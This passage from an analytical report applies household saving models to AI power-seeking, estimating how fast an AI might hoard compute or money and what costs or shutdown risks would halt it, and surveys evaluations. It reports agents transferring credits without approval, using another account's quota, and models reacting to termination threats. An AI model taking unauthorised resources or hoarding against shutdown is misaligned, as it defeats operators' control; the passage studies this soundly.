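J. Dmitri Gallow reaches a similarly cautious conclusion. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may be biased toward keeping options open, but that this need not lead them to disempower humans. Disempowering humans could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with, and a bias toward preserving options is weaker than a desire to make them as secure as possible. Gallow also warns against building the conclusion into the definition of power. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without drawbacks, it is always useful, but only because the definition excludes the drawbacks.

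### A qualified defense

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to state what is right about the thesis. Tarsney counts an agent as gaining power when it can choose from a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. The paper considers an agent that maximizes expected utility but whose goals are unknown, so each outcome is equally likely to be the one it prefers. Such an agent is almost certain to choose a situation that widens its choices in every direction, as having more money or computing power might.

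Tarsney answers Gallow's objection by arguing that such an agent will also give something up or take some risk to gain power, which isn't true merely by definition. But the agent may be willing to give up very little, and real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of situations by power can cover every such choice and still predict what agents with unknown goals will do. An agent satisfied with most outcomes wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent satisfied with only a few wants a better chance of getting one of them.

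The thesis is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. Tarsney argues that most agents would find this tempting unless they already expect very good results without it or would lose a lot by trying. The 32-paperclip agent clearly falls under the first exception because it has so little left to gain. The thesis may have little predictive value in a world of many competing agents, where none can hope for absolute power and seeking it is dangerous.

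Thorstad's point about training stands, because Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals. Tarsney replies that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry. That is a good argument for caution, but it does not show how much power such an agent would seek.

Omohundro, Bostrom, Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Thorstad, and Tarsney do not model precautionary saving, though Bostrom's footnotes on testing and discounting come close. They mostly ask whether an agent would prefer more resources to less, and a buffer-stock saver does, even when its wealth is at the target.

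## Applying the saving model to AI systems

The debate over instrumental convergence leaves open how much of its existing resources an AI system would keep instead of using. The saving model can help answer this question.

### Matching the terms

Economists built the model for households, so each term needs a counterpart in an AI system. Tarsney points out that power-seeking theorems typically assume an agent that maximizes a discounted sum of rewards, which provides a discount factor, β. Benson-Tilsen and Soares let resources used at one step generate new resources at the next, which provides a counterpart to the return on savings, R. Most of the other counterparts have to be inferred.

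| Term | Counterpart in an AI system | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | Compute, money or materials used up on the goal | Inference |
| Risky income | New compute, funds or permissions, which operators may cut off | Inference |
| Discount factor β | Weight on later results | Published, in theorems with discounted rewards |
| Discount factor β | Chance of still running next period | Inference, from models of household mortality |
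| Gross return R | Growth of invested resources | Published, in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model |
| Holding cost | Upkeep, risk of detection, resistance from people or rivals | Inference; published arguments mention such drawbacks but do not price them per unit held |
| Relative risk aversion ρ | How fast extra resources lose their value to the goal | Inference |

Some resources can't be saved. Unused processor time is lost, so its R is zero, while prepaid cloud credits keep their value (R = 1) until they expire. A permission lasts until somebody withdraws it, so it is more like a source of income than a stock. An AI system could therefore want more access to compute without being able to build up a reserve of it.

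### Precaution and investment

An agent may hold resources to guard against a shortage or to earn a return on them. Only the first motive is precautionary, and it disappears if the agent's future income becomes certain. Guaranteeing an AI system's supply of compute would therefore shrink its precautionary reserve but would not remove its reason to invest.

A goal that is linear in resources separates the two motives completely. Suppose every unit spent adds the same amount to the goal, as it might for the chess robot if each win took equal resources. Marginal utility is then constant (ρ = 0), so a shortage lowers the agent's utility by no more than an equal windfall raises it, and income risk gives the agent no reason to save.

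The agent's behavior depends on βR. A unit spent now is worth 1, and a unit invested for n periods is worth (βR)ⁿ. The agent spends everything at once if βR is 0.95, but if βR is 1.05, it invests everything and spends only in the last period. If there is no last period, it can always do better by waiting longer, so it has no best plan.

### When resources grow by 50% a period

Most goals probably lie between a linear goal and one the agent can complete. Suppose an AI system receives one unit of compute each period with certainty, and let β = 0.96, ρ = 2 and R = 1.5. Then βR is 1.44, and the absolute patience factor is its square root, 1.2. The agent meets Carroll and Shanker's return impatience condition because 1.2 is below R, so it keeps spending a positive share of its wealth. It fails their growth impatience condition because 1.2 is above the income growth factor G, which is 1 when income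 is constant.

The agent spends 20% of its total wealth each period, counting its future income, which is worth two units today.

| Period | Cash on hand | Spent on the goal | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 16.6 | 3.7 | 12.9 |
| 20 | 113 | 23 | 90 |
| 50 | 27,299 | 5,460 | 21,839 |

Cash on hand grows by 60% in the first period and later by close to 20% a period. None of this saving is precautionary, since the agent faces no risk. Risky income would increase its saving at first but, as with a very rich household, would hardly affect its long-run growth. The agent also spends more on its goal every period, so an observer would not see it neglecting the goal to hoard.

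A higher ρ slows the accumulation but does not stop it:

| ρ | Share of total wealth spent each period | Long-run growth per period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 44% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 28% | 8% |
| 10 | 31% | 4% |

Whenever βR is above 1, so is (βR)^(1/ρ), however large ρ is. If ρ is below about 0.9, return impatience fails too, and the agent postpones spending indefinitely, like the agent with the linear goal.

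These figures depend on the length of a period. If the same 50% return took ten years and the agent discounted the future by 4% a year, β for the whole period would be 0.66 and βR would be 0.997, just low enough to end unlimited growth. The figures also assume the agent can earn 50% on any amount. In the economy of savers, returns fell as capital accumulated, and an AI system's returns would also fall if it ran out of good uses for its compute.

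### What it would cost to stop the growth

Suppose upkeep or losses take a fixed share h of everything the agent holds. The net return is then 1.5(1 − h), and βR falls below 1 only if

h > 1 − 1/1.44 = 0.306

A cost proportional to the reserve stops long-run growth only if it exceeds about 31% a period, which leaves the agent a net return of at most 4%. A 10% cost slows growth from 20% to 14%, and a 20% cost slows it to 7%. A fixed fee has even less effect: paying 0.1 units every period would delay the agent by a little over half a period and leave its long-run growth rate unchanged.

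A constant risk of shutdown works like a proportional cost because it multiplies β by the chance of survival. A risk that someone seizes the whole reserve works the same way, since a saved unit then pays off only if the reserve isn't seized. With the same parameters, either risk would also have to exceed 31% a period. A risk of losing only part of the reserve can have the opposite effect, because an agent with ρ above 1 may save more when the return is riskier, as Sandmo found for households. The agent would also have an extra reason to save if a larger reserve made shutdown less likely.

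Detection and resistance might instead increase with the size of the reserve. Suppose the cost of holding one more unit rises by 0.1% of that unit for every unit the agent already holds. This cost reaches 30.6% at 306 units, where the reserve settles. If the cost rises a tenth as fast, the reserve settles at about 3,060 units.

### Finite targets can be enormous

Impatience can also produce a savings target too large to be reassuring. Carroll and Jeanne derived a formula for a worker who might permanently lose a job. It also applies to an AI system whose operators might permanently cut off its income but leave it running with its savings. As an example, suppose the chance of this is 1% per period, with ρ = 2, no income growth and no return on savings (R = 1).

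The target is 22 periods' income with β = 0.96, 141 with β = 0.99, and about 1,900 with β = 0.999. All three agents are impatient and have a finite target, but the last one could accumulate for hundreds of periods before anyone could tell it from an agent with no target.

### Tasks with an end

An agent has less reason to hold resources when its task is finite. Suppose the computing time a job needs is normally distributed, with a mean of about 100 hours and a standard deviation of 20, and being one hour short is 1,000 times as bad for the agent as having one hour left over. Arrow and colleagues' inventory formula then gives a best stock of about 162 hours.

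The agent keeps only a modest stock of hours because any left over are wasted. But Bostrom's paperclip agent would always have a use for leftover hours, since it could spend them on further checks, unless those checks had some downside for it.

### Resources valued for themselves

An AI system might come to value resources for their own sake without its designers intending it. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. The agent also learned the goal of collecting keys, and when keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that a model trained on vast amounts of text would make such a crude mistake, since any current language model can explain why it is a mistake. But as Turner argued, a model can understand a goal without having it.

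As in Ma and Toda's model, the effect on a rich agent's reserve would depend on whether its desire for resources fades more slowly than its desire to spend. The key-collecting agent shows that training can produce a desire for resources, but not how fast that desire would fade.

### Rivals

In a contest, a rival's reserve can make one's own more valuable, whereas savers in a market economy lower one another's returns. Economists often analyze contests with a model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980, though applying it to AI systems is again an inference. Suppose two agents compete each period for a prize worth 100. Each receives a share of the prize equal to its share of their combined resources, and each unit of resources costs 1 to hold.

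| Rival holds | Best reserve |
|---|---|
| 4 | 16 |
| 9 | 21 |
| 25 | 25 |
| 49 | 21 |
| 100 | 0 |

When the rival raises its reserve from 4 to 9, the value of one more unit to an agent holding 16 rises from 1 to 1.44. Each agent therefore has a reason to save more as the other's reserve grows, until both hold 25 units and their combined holding costs equal half the prize. However, a rival that is far enough ahead discourages an agent from saving more.

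The reserves are finite because the prize is fixed and holding reserves has a cost. Halving that cost would double the reserves. With ten agents instead of two, each would hold only 9 units, but their total would rise from 50 to 90. The prize might instead grow in proportion to everyone's combined resources, for example if the winners took over whatever the losers held. Each extra unit would then be worth the same as the last, and nothing would limit the reserves as long as that value exceeded the holding cost.

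### How patient are language models?

Several research groups have estimated β by offering language models a choice between a payment now and a larger one later. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 immediately and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. They asked each question 20 times, swapping the order of the options half the time, and looked for the interest rate that best explained each model's choices.

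The implied discount rates ran from 3.8% a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, corresponding to a β of 0.96 to 0.89. Most models chose consistently. In a test that added one of 36 names for the user, the names made little difference, and differences between models explained 98% of the variation. If these were the models' own discount factors, and each could earn 50% a year on its resources, βR would be above 1.3 for all of them.

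But the models were choosing on behalf of a user, and a user who can earn 5% in a bank should take the later payment whenever it offers more than 5%, however impatient they are, because money in the bank can be spent at any time. Rates of around 5% may therefore reflect what the models have learned about interest rates. The models could also use a different rate when asked. When Fish and colleagues specified an interest rate between 1% and 20%, the 15 models they tested chose correctly at least 94% of the time.

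Other methods give very different estimates. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a psychological questionnaire in which a reward D days away is worth 1/(1 + kD) of an immediate one. They report that k is about 0.013 for people and three to eight times lower for language models. By that formula, a reward six months away keeps about 30% of its value for a person and 56% to 77% for a model. The rates in *EconEvals* imply that it keeps 94% to 98% for a model. The two studies tested different models, but the gap is large enough to make any single value of β doubtful.

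Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found that reasoning step by step made a small model more impatient and a somewhat larger one more patient. They could more than triple the odds that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, would prefer a long-term option by altering its internal activity. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner chose later payments when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future.

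Some models may not have a usable β. According to *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones did not follow the regular pattern that discounting implies. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and in some versions the money had to arrive by a deadline of one to five years. Only the smaller payment could meet that deadline, yet Qwen3-4B chose the larger one about half the time, apparently because of the order of the options. Several frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose the smaller payment in at least 95% of these cases.

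The most capable models can thus make coherent choices about time, but their patience seems to depend on the role and instructions they receive. None of these choices involved uncertain income or a reserve, so they are not evidence about prudence or ρ.

### Agents with money to spend

AI agents manage a stock of money in tests where they run businesses. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. The goal is therefore linear in money by design, with a fixed end date. GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515 on average over five runs and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

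Those balances measure how well the models can earn a return, so they are evidence about R. They don't show that the models want money beyond what the task rewards. Even a cash reserve during the year would be ambiguous, because an agent with a linear goal and no aversion to risk may keep some money to restock after slow sales and protect its future profits.

Returns in real markets have been much worse. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five online businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business began with $1,000 and that all 15 lost money. One that sold funeral programs made two sales and lost $503, while another lost $18 without selling anything. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89. It made no sales and spent only $65 per business on advertising.

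Keeping most of the money was the right decision if each dollar spent would bring back less than a dollar. An agent protecting a reserve and a profit maximizer that expected poor sales would both have kept the cash, so the result is consistent with either precaution or low expected returns. The test was also far too short to show whether any of the agents would have stopped accumulating money once they were rich.

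In another trial, Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the agent had 24 hours and was told to grow an app business as much as possible, "now". Its balance fell from $350 to $250.50, with no new revenue. Because the agent was told to be impatient, its behavior is weak evidence about any patience of its own.

A large stockpile can have causes unrelated to saving. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Stockholm café whose AI manager ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a handful of employees. A member of the team at Andon Labs suspected that the manager had forgotten its earlier orders. It also failed to order bread in time on some days, which is hard to explain as extreme caution about running out.

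### Do agents take resources nobody asked them to take?

The most direct evidence comes from tests that give an agent an ordinary job and an opportunity to take more than it should. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten models on seven such jobs, each in eight versions, for a total of 1,680 trials. In one job, a cloud service is about to exceed its budget, and the agent can move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent can submit a computing job through someone else's account, which has a higher quota.

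The agents took a shortcut of this kind in 86 trials, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. Some of the shortcuts, such as overriding maintenance controls, had little to do with resources.

When the rules forbade the shortcut, agents took it in 4 of 210 trials if the approved method worked and in 37 of 210 if it could not succeed. Telling them that the task was critical made no difference. When the rules allowed the shortcut, agents took it in about 8% of trials where it was useful and 0.5% where it was not. This pattern fits instrumental convergence, in which agents take resources because those resources help with the task, better than it fits a desire for resources for their own sake.

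These agents were still not necessarily building a reserve. In one trial of the budget job, safe savings left a shortfall of 500 credits, and the model GLM-5.1 transferred exactly 500 from another team, with nothing extra for later. But the job had no later period to save for, so even a very cautious agent might have done the same.

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) looked for unnecessary acquisition over a somewhat longer run. Seven models worked as system administrators on a Linux machine, completing ten tasks in sequence with up to 25 steps per task. An AI judge flagged actions that went beyond what the task needed. It flagged resource acquisition, which included hoarding and unnecessary data collection, at an average rate of 0.87% across 2,800 tasks. Human reviewers rejected 11 of the 51 cases the judge had flagged as power-seeking of any kind, and the corrected rates ranged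 from zero to 5.6% per model.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, and it often began later tasks before anyone assigned them. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this to hallucination, since the model guessed from the tasks' names what they required. They tuned the judge not to count routine use of administrator privileges, so a stricter definition would have given higher rates.

Some runs included a warning that the operators would terminate the model if its success rate ended below 70%. This is a risk to β and could have led the models to seize resources as protection. The judge flagged power-seeking in 1% of tasks with this warning alone and in 2% without it, although the study was too small to detect modest effects. Claude Opus 4.6 did react to the threat, often checking its success rate and returning to failed tasks when the rate fell below 70%. That resembles a household rebuilding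 its buffer, but the operators set the threshold, and Azarm and colleagues do not report whether the model tried to build up a margin above it.

In both sets of tests, the models rarely took more than their tasks needed, at least in short jobs with clear instructions. These models were older than the ones that ran the 15 businesses. Azarm and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks may be too short for instrumental convergence to appear and recommend tests lasting days or weeks.

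To find out whether an agent has a finite target, experimenters would have to vary its starting stock and the reliability of its supply, as well as run longer tests. Longer tests alone would not be enough, because an agent that is still below its target accumulates, as does an agent with no target. An agent with a precautionary target should run down a large enough initial stock and hold less when its supply is guaranteed, while an agent that holds resources as an investment should keep accumulating in both cases.
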